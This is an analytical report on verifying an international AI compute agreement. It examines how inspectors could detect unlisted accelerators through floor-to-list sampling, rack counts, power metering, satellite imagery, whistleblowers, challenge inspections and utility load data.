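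A government would be harder to catch than a smuggler in some ways. Reporters found the dealers because dealers have to attract customers, but a government that wants the chips for itself doesn't need to advertise. In Epoch AI's model, only about 18 percent of smuggled chips bypass the dealers, but a state program could bypass them entirely. It could also tell its customs officers and police to ignore the shipments, and its employees would take a much greater risk by talking to inspectors than a broker takes by talking to a journalist.

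In other ways, inspectors would have an advantage over today's enforcers. US officials cannot simply enter a Chinese data center to look for smuggled chips, but a treaty could give inspectors access. Inspectors might also have more money. US export enforcement has an annual budget of $55 million, while CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases.

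Prices roughly indicate how much enforcement has hindered smuggling. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 1,000 H100s would cost $31 million from a legitimate seller and $47 million to $62 million from a smuggler. That premium might discourage a small company, but a government that wanted a secret training run could easily afford it.

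A government could also build a hidden cluster from domestically made accelerators that it kept out of the records from the start. Smuggling cases can't be used to estimate how many of these there might be, because they involve chips that crossed a border after a recorded sale.

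## Can inspectors find unlisted chips inside a declared data center?

A data center that inspectors already visit may contain unlisted chips. A list-to-floor check can't find them, because inspectors ask to see only the chips on the list. To find unlisted chips, inspectors need a floor-to-list check, in which they pick an installed chip, read its identifier and look for it in the declared inventory. If it isn't listed, the chip is undeclared.

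Auditors check a company's stock in both directions. A standard that took effect in the UK and Ireland in 2010, reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, suggests tracing some items from the records to the warehouse and others from the warehouse to the records. A teaching case in McGraw Hill's *Willis & Adams International* calls tracing from the warehouse to the records a "floor to sheet" test.

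### Picking chips from the floor

Suppose 2 percent of the chips installed in a building are not on the list. Each random pick has a 98 percent chance of missing them, so the probability that n independent picks all miss is 0.98^n. For 149 picks this is just under 0.05, which gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one unlisted chip. In the earlier example, 1,000 unlisted chips next to 100,000 listed ones would make up 0.99 percent of the total, and inspectors would need 302 picks, almost the same as the 299 needed for a run on listed chips.

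The calculation assumes that inspectors are equally likely to pick any installed chip and that the picks are independent. Checking whole racks, the cabinets that hold servers, can break the second assumption. A rack may contain 72 AI chips, so inspectors could save time by choosing two racks at random and reading all 144 identifiers, nearly as many as before. But if the unlisted chips fill whole racks, the chance of finding one falls to about 4 percent, because the inspectors have made only two independent picks.

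The first assumption fails if inspectors can't enter every room. If all the unlisted chips are in one of ten rooms and inspectors open nine at random, their chance of finding any is at most 90 percent, however many chips they examine. The chance may be zero if the operator chooses which rooms to open or if the room with the unlisted chips isn't on the plans.

To pick chips at random, inspectors first have to number every place where a chip could be, by room, rack and slot. The building plan then becomes the sampling frame, so inspectors can't pick chips from a room missing from the plan, just as they can't pick chips from a cluster missing from the list. An unlisted chip could also carry the serial number of a listed chip elsewhere in the building. To catch this, inspectors have to compare where they find each serial number with the position given in the declared inventory.

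### Rooms, plans and exits

Baker's 2023 plan covers declared data centers as well as factories (see the section on production records). Inspectors would search for hardware missing from the declaration ("undeclared item inspections") and check the building's design.

| Where unlisted chips might be | Proposed checks |
|---|---|
| In a declared server room | Count the chips and read the identifiers of a selection |
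| In a room declared to contain no chips | Look inside, use equipment that can detect chips, and leave cameras |
| In a room missing from the plans | Compare the building with its declared design, and watch for construction with cameras, microphones and satellites |
| On the move during the inspection | Watch the exits of rooms and of the building, and inspect whatever leaves |

Nuclear inspectors compare a facility with its building plans, a process called design information verification. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors begin during construction, when hidden rooms and pipes are easier to see. Most of today's AI data centers were built before any agreement existed, so inspectors would have to measure finished buildings. Suppose the outer walls enclose 10,000 square meters, but the rooms, corridors and walls on the plan add up to 9,900. The missing 100 square meters would be enough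 for a substantial cluster. At three square meters per rack, including its share of the aisle, 1,000 accelerators in racks of 72 would take up only about 42 square meters.

Baker recommends inspecting at random times and with little warning, so that staff have no time to rearrange equipment. Nuclear inspectors had to give 24 hours' notice for some visits to declared facilities until newer agreements cut this to two hours or less. Even two hours could be enough to move a few servers, which is why the plan has inspectors at the exits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose permanent joint monitoring of every entrance, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to at some missile plants. They think a data center's existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them.

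Baker thought all of these measures had a significant chance of detecting a violation, but did not include the searches for unlisted chips among those likely to succeed at least 90 percent of the time. The 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues is more cautious and treats inspections, cameras and design checks as supplements, because each either has a narrow scope or can be evaded even when inspectors do it well. They can still make other checks more effective. For example, an operator who needs a secret room has to involve builders and electricians, any of whom might reveal it.

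### From racks to chips

Anyone who walks into a data center will recognize it as one, as Scher and colleagues point out, but nobody can tell by looking whether it holds 100,000 accelerators or 101,000. Inspectors have a practical way to find out, which is to count the racks, because manufacturers build racks to standard designs.

The current design from Nvidia, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 Rubin GPUs. They sit four to a tray, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, so a full rack has 18 computing trays, in addition to nine trays of switches that connect the GPUs. Suppose an operator declares 1,400 of these racks and inspectors count every rack in the building:

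| Step | Count |
|---|---|
| All racks in the building | 2,000 |
| Racks with no accelerators | 586 |
| NVL72 racks | 1,414 |
| GPUs found, at 72 per rack | 101,808 |
| GPUs declared | 100,800 |
| Unlisted GPUs | 1,008 |

Inspectors can detect a cluster of about 1,000 chips from the extra 14 racks. They can count all 2,000 racks instead of sampling them, so the count has no sampling error.

The result depends on sorting the racks correctly. Nvidia sells five kinds of rack for this system, including some for ordinary processors, storage and network equipment. Another, the Groq 3 LPX, contains a different kind of accelerator for running trained models, and an agreement would have to specify whether it counts. Inspectors should therefore open some racks of every type to check that those declared as storage contain no GPUs and that NVL72 racks are full. They also need an agreed definition of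 a chip, because Nvidia's own total of 1,296 chips for an NVL72 includes memory, network chips and ordinary processors.

A hidden cluster takes fewer racks as chips get faster. At 16-bit precision, a common number format for training, one Rubin GPU performs about 4,000 trillion operations per second, roughly four times as many as an H100. Four NVL72 racks, with 72 GPUs each, would therefore match the 1,000 H100s in the earlier example. They would make up less than 0.3 percent of the racks in a building with 1,400.

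Inspectors also cannot tell from a rack count whether the chips work, as the allegations of substituted servers in the Supermicro case illustrate. They still need to test a sample.

### Power accounting

Scher and Thiergart propose checking the count against electricity use, a method they call power accounting. Inspectors estimate how much power the declared chips should draw and compare the figure with a meter. If the meter shows more than expected, there may be extra chips:

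possible extra chips = (metered power − expected power) ÷ power per chip

One estimate, based on the datasheet for an Nvidia server, is that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. If inspectors can predict the site's power draw only to within 5 percent, they have to tolerate an unexplained 6.5 megawatts, which is enough to run another 5,000 H100s. To notice a cluster of 1,000, they would have to predict the total to within 1 percent.

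Published figures for power per chip differ by far more than that. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. If a site's chips averaged 1 kilowatt, the 100,000 declared chips would draw 100 megawatts. An inspector who expected them to draw 130 megawatts would see nothing odd if 30,000 undeclared chips brought the reading up to that level.

The uncertainty has several sources:

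- **Utilization.** Chips draw less power when they are waiting for work or data. If average power per chip falls by 1 percent, the site's draw falls by as much as 1,000 H100s use.
- **Cooling.** The power needed for cooling changes with the weather and the design of the building. If cooling adds 15 percent to the chips' draw in winter and 20 percent in summer, the difference is again 6.5 megawatts.
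- **Networking and other equipment.** Switches, storage and ordinary processors draw power too, and the amount depends on how the operator uses them.
- **Differing efficiency.** Scher and Thiergart warn that the method is difficult at sites that mix chip generations, or AI chips with other chips.

Newer chips also make a given gap more serious. Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts of site power per GPU. An unexplained 6.5 megawatts could therefore power 2,600 Rubin GPUs. At 16-bit precision, they would match about 10,000 H100s, twice the computing power that older chips would provide with the same 6.5 megawatts.

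Operators also have ordinary commercial reasons to vary how many chips share a power supply. Nvidia says its MaxLPS design and software package fits up to 40 percent more GPUs into the same site power limit. According to Nvidia's developer blog, the software gives unused power to the GPUs that need it, and warmer cooling water reduces the power used for cooling. Nvidia also invites customers to test whether four of its older 72-GPU racks (288 GPUs) can do more work than three (216 GPUs) within the same limit. A site's power limit is therefore a poor guide to the number of chips inside, even if the operator is honest.

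Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty by putting a meter on every declared rack, so they no longer have to predict what those racks should draw. They would subtract the total of the rack readings from the reading at the site's main supply, then check whether the remainder is reasonable for everything else. Suppose the servers draw the 130 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment draw a further 26. A 5 percent uncertainty in 26 megawatts is 1.3 megawatts, equal to 1,000 H100s. This is five times better than before, but if all the rack meters read half a percent too high, they would still mask about 500 H100s.

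These calculations all assume that all the site's power passes through the meters. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may need to search for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and could compare the meter readings with the building's cooling equipment and heat output.

### How much computation a meter can rule out

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives a limit on how precisely an inspector can estimate a chip's computation from a power reading. The paper concerns hidden work on a machine the inspector knows about, not unlisted machines, but both problems arise because power draw is only loosely related to computation.

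They assumed a perfect meter and an inspector who can confirm that the declared work really ran. They then calculated β, the largest amount of hidden work that the reading can't exclude, as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. Two things limit it. The hidden work must fit into the energy that honest work might plausibly have used, and into the time that the declared work leaves free. In simplified notation:

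β = the smaller of

- h × (r_max − r_min) / r_hidden + ΔP / (r_hidden × F)
- (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The declared work uses between r_min and r_max joules per operation, and hidden work uses at least r_hidden. ΔP is the uncertainty in the power the machine draws for anything other than computing, F is its top speed in the declared format, and γ is how many times faster hidden work could run in a different format. More declared work can conceal more energy use but leaves less time for hidden work, so β is largest at an intermediate value of h.

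Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. Energy per operation varied about 25-fold across number formats and data. Within 16-bit work, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The least energy-intensive hidden operation used 0.51 picojoules, and the uncertainty in other power was 41.2 watts. With F at 312 trillion operations per second and γ at 2, the worst case is β = 1.16, which occurs when the declared work uses 42 percent of capacity. An inspector reading the meter therefore can't rule out more hidden work than the whole machine could do in the declared format. β can exceed 1 because hidden work in a simpler format can run faster.

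The upper bound of 1.16 is cautious because it takes the worst value of each quantity, and a real schedule of work might never combine them all. To test how much work could actually be hidden, the researchers compared pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one with hidden work and one without. The most they hid this way was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so the true limit for this meter lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

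More information brings the bound down. Each row of the table keeps the conditions above it.

| What the inspector also knows or assumes | β in the worst case |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two AI workloads in the tests | 0.071 |
| The machine stays loaded with data throughout | 0.059 |

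The results in the lower rows depend on conditions that may not hold. Re-running the work helps only if the inspector knows the clock speed at which the operator's chip ran, and nobody has a deployable way to establish that. Without the clock speed, the bound stays at about 1. The drop to 0.071 also depends on an assumption about what a violator would want to compute. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power readings alone constrain computation only weakly, and recommend combining them with other measurements. They read energy from the chip's own counter, whereas a meter on the supply cable would add errors from power conversion and cooling.

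The paper leaves open how to extend the bound from one chip to a whole site. As a rough indication of scale only, 5.9 percent of the work of 100,000 chips is the work of 5,900 chips, several times the size of the hidden cluster in the example. Of the two limits, only the energy limit would apply to unlisted chips, because they don't need free time on the declared machines.

### What sensors may do better

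Baker and colleagues were more optimistic in July 2025. They proposed sensors outside the chips as one of six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough by itself once researchers solved the remaining problems. They thought it might be possible to relate power to computation with small errors for any given workload. The A100 study, which Mauricio Baker coauthored, suggests that this is much harder when the operator is trying to mislead the inspector.

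The two papers disagree less than this suggests. The 2025 paper listed the conversion from power to computation as an unsolved problem and predicted that external devices would be most useful while an agreement could tolerate large errors. It also proposed sensors for a narrower purpose, checking how operators use declared clusters, and relied on tracking chips from the factory to detect undeclared ones. It offered alternatives that don't require knowing how much energy each operation uses, such as comparing a chip's pattern of power draw with the one expected from its declared work.

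Recent results for that approach are better. Roughly once a second, training alternates between computing, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging data between chips, which takes less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter at the site's main supply that takes at least two readings a second. At a site that claimed to be mainly running finished models, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised large training runs within five minutes, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. Over a full day, it caught at least 87 percent of runs that used the most effective disguise tested, with a 0.1 percent false alarm rate.

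The simulation doesn't yet show that a meter could find a small unlisted cluster. The run to be detected used 90 percent of the power for AI work, while four smaller training runs, each using just over 1 percent, were part of the normal background. A cluster of 1,000 chips at a site with 100,000 would look much like one of those smaller runs. The meter would be more useful at a site that declares no training, because any power cycle typical of training would be suspicious there. Other equipment with a similar cycle could still cause a false alarm.

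Measurements closer to the chip are more precise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and trained a detector on the declared work. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second intervals with undeclared training, including training disguised in five ways, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The tests used a small model and an operator who didn't adapt to the detector. The sensor also monitors only the chip it is attached to, so inspectors would have to find an unlisted chip first.

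### Access and secrecy

| Check | Access inspectors need | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Floor-to-list picks | Every room, and the inside of some racks | Hardware and how the operator arranges it |
| Rack count | Every room | Number and type of machines |
| Design check | Building plans and visits, ideally during construction | Security layout |
| Exit monitoring | Entrances, and permission to search equipment | Deliveries and movements of staff |
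| Site power meter | The main supply and any backup supplies | When the site is busy, and possibly the type of work |
| Rack or chip sensors | Power cables at each rack or server | More detail about the work, possibly including model design |

Floor-to-list picks cause the most interruption. To estimate inspection costs, Baker assumed that examining one chip would disrupt 100. At that rate, 149 picks could temporarily disrupt up to 14,900 chips, about 15 percent of a site with 100,000. Even so, Baker expected the direct costs of a full inspection system to be similar to or lower than those states already accept for nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency made about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, while there are an estimated 100 to 1,000 large data centers of all kinds.

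A rack count takes much less time and exposes much less secret information. An honest operator has already declared how many accelerators it has and where they are, so inspectors learn little confidential information by counting them.

Power sensors disrupt the data center's work less but can reveal more sensitive information. The paper on hidden computation cites experiments in which observers recovered a model's design from a GPU's magnetic emissions. A single meter for the whole site reveals much less than a sensor on each chip because it combines the signals of thousands of chips, but it is also less useful for finding a small cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the operator take apart a random sample of the sensors to look for spying equipment, keeping the rest off the internet, and having inspectors read them on site under escort. Inspectors also need the sensors to be sealed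 so that they can detect tampering.

Finer sensors would also be expensive to install. A few standard meters may cover an entire site, but measuring each chip's power precisely could mean modifying thousands of servers. Kimpson's method also requires inspectors to first record the declared work on the operator's own hardware. If the operator later adds a legitimate type of work that is missing from the recording, the detector flags it as suspicious, and inspectors need access again. They also have to make sure that no forbidden training is running while they record. Otherwise, the detector can learn to accept that training and later miss the same kind without any visible sign of failure.

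## Could a large undeclared data center be found from outside?

Inspectors already know the address of a declared data center, but if an operator keeps undeclared accelerators in a separate building, inspectors must find that building and then get inside. Outside observers can usually find a data center of about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, when nobody is hiding it. It is much less certain that they could find one that a government was hiding, because almost all the public evidence comes from sites that companies built openly.

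### What a large site gives off

A site with tens of thousands of accelerators is hard to build and run without leaving signs, but most of those signs show only that the building uses a lot of electricity.

| Sign | What can detect it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Satellites, aircraft, building permits | A large building, and sometimes its owner and purpose |
| Cooling plant | Satellites, aircraft | Equipment for removing a lot of heat |
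| Heat | Infrared satellites | A large load in operation |
| Substations and power lines | Satellites, utility records | A large electrical load |
| Purchases | Sellers' and suppliers' records, financial intelligence | AI chips, if the records include them |
| Workforce | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence agencies | AI chips and their use, if the source knows about them |

An image can show that a building removes 50 megawatts of heat, but the machines inside might be training a model, storing files or mining cryptocurrency. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Smelters, chip factories and paper mills also draw power around the clock.

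Cooling equipment is the best clue in an image. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* cites massive chillers as a key reason analysts can find large sites. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters, but it may have a row of tall cooling towers beside it. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual.

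Power lines are also easy to see. Scher and colleagues point out that public satellite images show the transmission lines that supply smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much power as a large data center. An operator could bury the lines, but the digging would take a long time and would be visible to satellites. Scher and colleagues doubt that any large data center runs on buried lines today.

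Purchases and staffing can reveal the chips themselves. Sales records are the most direct source, though they have the gaps described earlier. Suppliers of other specialized data center equipment may also have useful records, and financial data can show unexplained hiring or chip rentals. A large training run needs technicians. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Some common faults require a person to unplug and reconnect a part, so staff and spare parts have to keep arriving after construction ends.

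### Sites that analysts have located

Epoch AI's catalog of AI data centers shows what outsiders can learn from these signs. According to its *Methodology*, analysts find sites through news reports, satellite images and their own earlier research, then use models to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that one Google site in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and has 237 megawatts of power for computing equipment. The estimate draws on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings and information on which chips were available. TechSpot reports that the analysts estimated the computing capacity of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio from land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and images of cooling equipment. They put the site's power draw at roughly 691 megawatts. Epoch AI also judged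 from a September 2025 image that two buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, were probably in full operation.

None of these companies was hiding its site. Much of the information came from permits and announcements that a secret project would try to avoid, and the analysts often knew where to look before they studied an image. The catalog is therefore better evidence that outsiders can measure a known site than that they can search a country for an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the catalog also gives other analysts limited help in reading images, because the published method focuses on energy calculations and does not explain the image analysis in detail.

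Data centers in China are harder for outside analysts to study than those in Ohio, but not impossible. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's Horinger data center. However, a state has less reason to hide a site it builds for commercial customers than one it builds to break a treaty.

### How small a site can be before observers miss it

Koopmanschap and Barten assessed how detection gets harder as a site shrinks. The table gives their results for sites that nobody is trying to hide. The last column counts ordinary data centers of all kinds that use at least as much power, since observers have to tell an AI site apart from these.

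| H100-equivalents | Power | Equipment visible outside | Assessment | Data centers worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant and power lines | Detectable | No estimate |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Mostly detectable | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Much harder | No direct estimate |
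| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-meter container | Nothing distinctive | 10,000–30,000 |

The range of 335 to 1,325 data centers is a 70 percent confidence interval from a 2023 study. It is probably an undercount because it misses some companies' own data centers and some in China. It also leaves out smelters and other industrial sites that draw similar amounts of power.

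The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. The limit is based mainly on one classifier, a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be much lower. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort, or an intelligence agency's better equipment, might reveal smaller sites.

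Newer chips have the opposite effect, because the limit depends on power and they do more work per watt. Epoch AI's figures for the Omaha site imply about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent today and about 0.44 kilowatts in the third quarter of 2028. Ten megawatts of computing equipment would then provide about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 8,400.

Even the present limit allows serious violations. At the speed Shavit assumed, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, more than twice the number in his projected training run.

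The methods also differ in the access they need:

- Satellites need no permission from the state they observe.
- Aircraft can show details a few centimeters across, but a government can close its airspace to them.
- Power monitoring needs the cooperation of electricity companies, and a site with its own generators may not appear in their records.
- Sensors for vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the building. They can help confirm a suspicion, especially about an underground site, but can't search a whole country.
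- Intercepted network traffic is a weak signal, because most of the distinctive traffic from a training run stays inside the site.

Ordinary sites can also cause false alarms. Suppose a country has 500 sites that draw more than 10 megawatts around the clock, and one of them is a hidden AI data center. An image analysis that flags 90 percent of AI sites and 5 percent of others would flag about 25 ordinary sites and probably the hidden one. If inspectors can visit 20 flagged sites in a year, they have about a 69 percent chance of finding it. A smaller cluster might be hidden among 5,000 sites. The same analysis would then flag about 250 ordinary sites, and the chance would fall to about 7 percent. Other records, if reliable, could clear many of these sites before anyone visits.

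All of this assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state tries to hide one, observers can't fully rule out even a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. They consider it very uncertain how much concealment could achieve.

### Satellites or people

The MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies heavily on satellites, thermal images, power monitoring and follow-up inspections to locate chips. Under its timetable, authorities would find every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Satellite images and power data are meant to let other countries check what each government declares.

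Baker and colleagues classify satellite images, inspections of suspected sites and suppliers' information as supplements, for the same reasons that they classify cameras and design checks that way. Their main defenses against hidden clusters include a chain of custody for chips, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence.

The draft's own ratings narrow the gap considerably. Scher and colleagues scored each method by how useful it would be for checking another country's declaration:

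| Method | 10,000 or more H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Not listed as useful |
| Power monitoring | Very useful | Not listed as useful | Not listed as useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Supply-chain tracking | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
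| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |

The MIRI researchers agree that satellites are little use against small sites, and that chip records and whistleblowers matter for sites of every size. Scher and Thiergart had already recommended tracking chips over "hoping to detect secret data centers," partly because developers may learn to train one model across many sites. The high rating for inspections also depends on other methods, because inspectors need a reason to visit one building rather than another.

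Part of the remaining disagreement comes from asking different questions. Scher and colleagues want to bring the world's chips under monitoring quickly. Most of those chips are in large data centers that nobody is hiding, and satellites are well suited to finding them. Baker and colleagues ask whether a method could work by itself against a state determined to deceive inspectors, which is a much stricter test. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan may not give enough assurance if a government deliberately undermines its own search for chips.

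Baker and colleagues count interviews and human intelligence among their six layers of verification, while the MIRI draft says that neither can be relied on. Neither side has data from an AI agreement. Baker and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how effective any of the personnel-based methods would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

A simple model shows how much those two things matter. If n people know about a hidden cluster and each independently has a chance r of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is

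1 − (1 − r)^n

OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors for GPT-4. If that many people knew about a violation and each had a 1 percent chance of revealing it, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one of them would. With 50 people, the figure falls to 39 percent. With 287 people who each have a 0.1 percent chance, it is 25 percent. These figures assume the chances are independent, which is unlikely because a government that vets and watches its staff affects all of them at once. Baker and colleagues expect AI systems to reduce the number of people a project needs, but someone would still have to build and maintain the data center.

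Both plans would encourage people to talk. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees meet inspectors regularly in person and see some of what their employer declared, so that they can recognize a false statement. The MIRI draft adds asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and voids any employment contract that forbids whistleblowing. Money could also help. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects.

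National intelligence agencies can work without the other state's cooperation, and nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from them. But an agency that reveals its evidence may also reveal its sources and methods, and other countries can find its claims hard to check. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller states could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, because each has a strong interest in catching the other.

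Work published in 2026 has moved the debate a little toward Baker and colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten support satellite searches for large sites that nobody is hiding, but their caution about concealment matches Baker and colleagues' objection. Scher, the MIRI draft's lead author, has since ranked ways to detect covert projects by informally weighing their costs and benefits in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Whistleblowers came first, followed by two kinds of intelligence gathering and interviews, with search warrants and inspections fifth. His paper is about banned research, which may need only a few chips, so the ranking is less relevant to a site with 50,000.

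The most detailed study of hiding a data center underwater is *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), which examines whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Satellites would probably not notice the heat from such a site, and underwater microphones might pick up its sound without identifying the source. Building and repairing it would be far more conspicuous. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables the site would need. Teague and colleagues consider this a much harder way to evade a treaty than hiding a data center on land.

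Their result suggests using satellites to watch for construction instead of searching only for finished sites. Governments would need to start watching before an agreement takes effect, because a site completed earlier may have few signs visible from outside. Nobody has published a trial in which analysts searched for a large AI data center that its owner had tried to hide, so the main question between the two plans remains open.

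### From suspicion to proof

A satellite image or an informant can lead inspectors to a building, but someone usually has to go inside to confirm that it contains AI chips. Baker and colleagues propose responding to ambiguous evidence in steps. The verifying side would first ask for an explanation and then investigate the site. If doubts remained, it could demand more intrusive checks, ask the state to pause some of its clusters or impose partial penalties.

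The MIRI draft sets deadlines for some of these steps. A government that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. Any member state with credible information can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the agreement's Executive Council approves the request, the host government must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Both the host and the requesting state must approve the inspectors. Each country receives at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

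In a day, an operator could hide a few servers but would struggle to empty a large site. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 standard servers, and the power and cooling equipment would still be there when the inspectors arrived. The draft bans any undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, so the inspectors would not have to show what the chips had computed.

The weak point is that the council must approve inspections by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection on its own territory, even though each most needs assurance about the other. The draft's article on inspections also sets no deadline for the council's decision. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter on paper, since member states have no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but Scher notes that no state has ever requested one. He suggests that an international judge,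 appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches instead, so that a government that had agreed to the arrangement in advance could not veto individual requests.

A government's refusal to allow an inspection is evidence that a building contains chips, but not proof. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation of its procedures, or presume that the state is hiding something worse. The first is easier to defend, because a government may also refuse to protect military secrets. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a suspected site holds a hidden cluster, and that governments refuse access to 80 percent of sites with clusters and 20 percent of those without. After a refusal, the chance of a cluster is 31 percent. If inspection rules protected unrelated secrets so well that governments refused access to only 2 percent of sites without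 clusters, the chance after a refusal would be 82 percent.

These odds matter because the MIRI draft lets a state act on "credible evidence" without first inspecting the site. The state should normally begin with measures such as sanctions or visa bans. As a last resort, it may sabotage the suspected site with a cyberattack or destroy the hardware by military force, and the council reviews whether the action complies with the agreement.

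## Can electricity data find many small undeclared sites?

A developer can also spread a training run over many small sites, so a search for large buildings may not be enough. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warned that sites below a regulator's monitoring threshold would escape thermal and electrical detection. Dan Parshall of the Canary Institute examined the claim about electrical detection in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* and found that a small site with its own electricity meter would usually stand out in utility data. Inspectors would have to look in person for a site that shares a much larger business's meter, because its electricity use would not stand out.

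### What a small site draws

Parshall's smallest site has 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would allow outside a monitored facility. An H100 server uses about 1 kilowatt per chip during training, so the site needs about 16 kilowatts before cooling. Cooling adds 30 to 110 percent. If it adds 60 percent, as he assumes, the site draws about 26 kilowatts day and night. An average American household draws 1.2 kilowatts, so the site uses as much electricity as about 20 homes. A newer Nvidia server with eight chips does slightly more work than 16 H100s and draws about 18 kilowatts with cooling, which is still as much as 15 homes.

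A house is therefore an unlikely place for such a site. The pole-mounted transformers that supply American homes can carry only about 25 to 50 kilowatts, and the chips would probably need a second air conditioner that ran all year. That leaves about 21 million commercial and industrial meters. Some 85 percent of the commercial ones are smart meters, which can record electricity use every 15 minutes or every hour. From these readings, a utility can calculate a customer's average load and its load factor:

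load factor = average load ÷ peak load

A business that averages 50 kilowatts and peaks at 100 has a load factor of 0.5, which is typical because most businesses close at night. A site that trains around the clock has a load factor close to 1. A site that ran only half the time would look more ordinary, but its operator would need twice as many chips to finish the same training run in the same time.

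Average load alone does little to narrow the search, because about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts. Load factor narrows it much more. In a sample of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a computer model of the national building stock, about 8 out of 492,000 did.

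These two results are far apart. If the share in the measured sample held nationally, about 3,700 of the 492,000 buildings would look suspicious. The true number is uncertain because the sample consists mostly of university and public buildings and the model exaggerates daily peaks. Still, inspectors could visit even 3,700 buildings. Neither result covers buildings that average 25 to 50 kilowatts, which is a bigger problem because a 16-chip site with its own meter would fall in that range.

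### Comparing meters along a line

A site that bypasses its meter does not appear in the customer's readings at all. To find it, a utility can use an energy balance, which compares the electricity entering a line with the amount that reaches customers' meters:

unexplained load = upstream reading − customers' readings − expected losses

Suppose the meter at the start of a neighborhood line reads 4,000 kilowatts, the customers' meters add up to 3,850, and the utility expects to lose 120 as heat in wires and transformers. That leaves 30 kilowatts unaccounted for, about what a 16-chip site would draw.

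The estimate of losses is the weak point of this method. Parshall cites a British study in which calculations from half-hourly readings understated losses on local networks by 9 to 24 percent. If the true losses were 120 kilowatts and the estimate was 24 percent too low, the utility would find about 29 kilowatts of unexplained load on a line with no hidden site.

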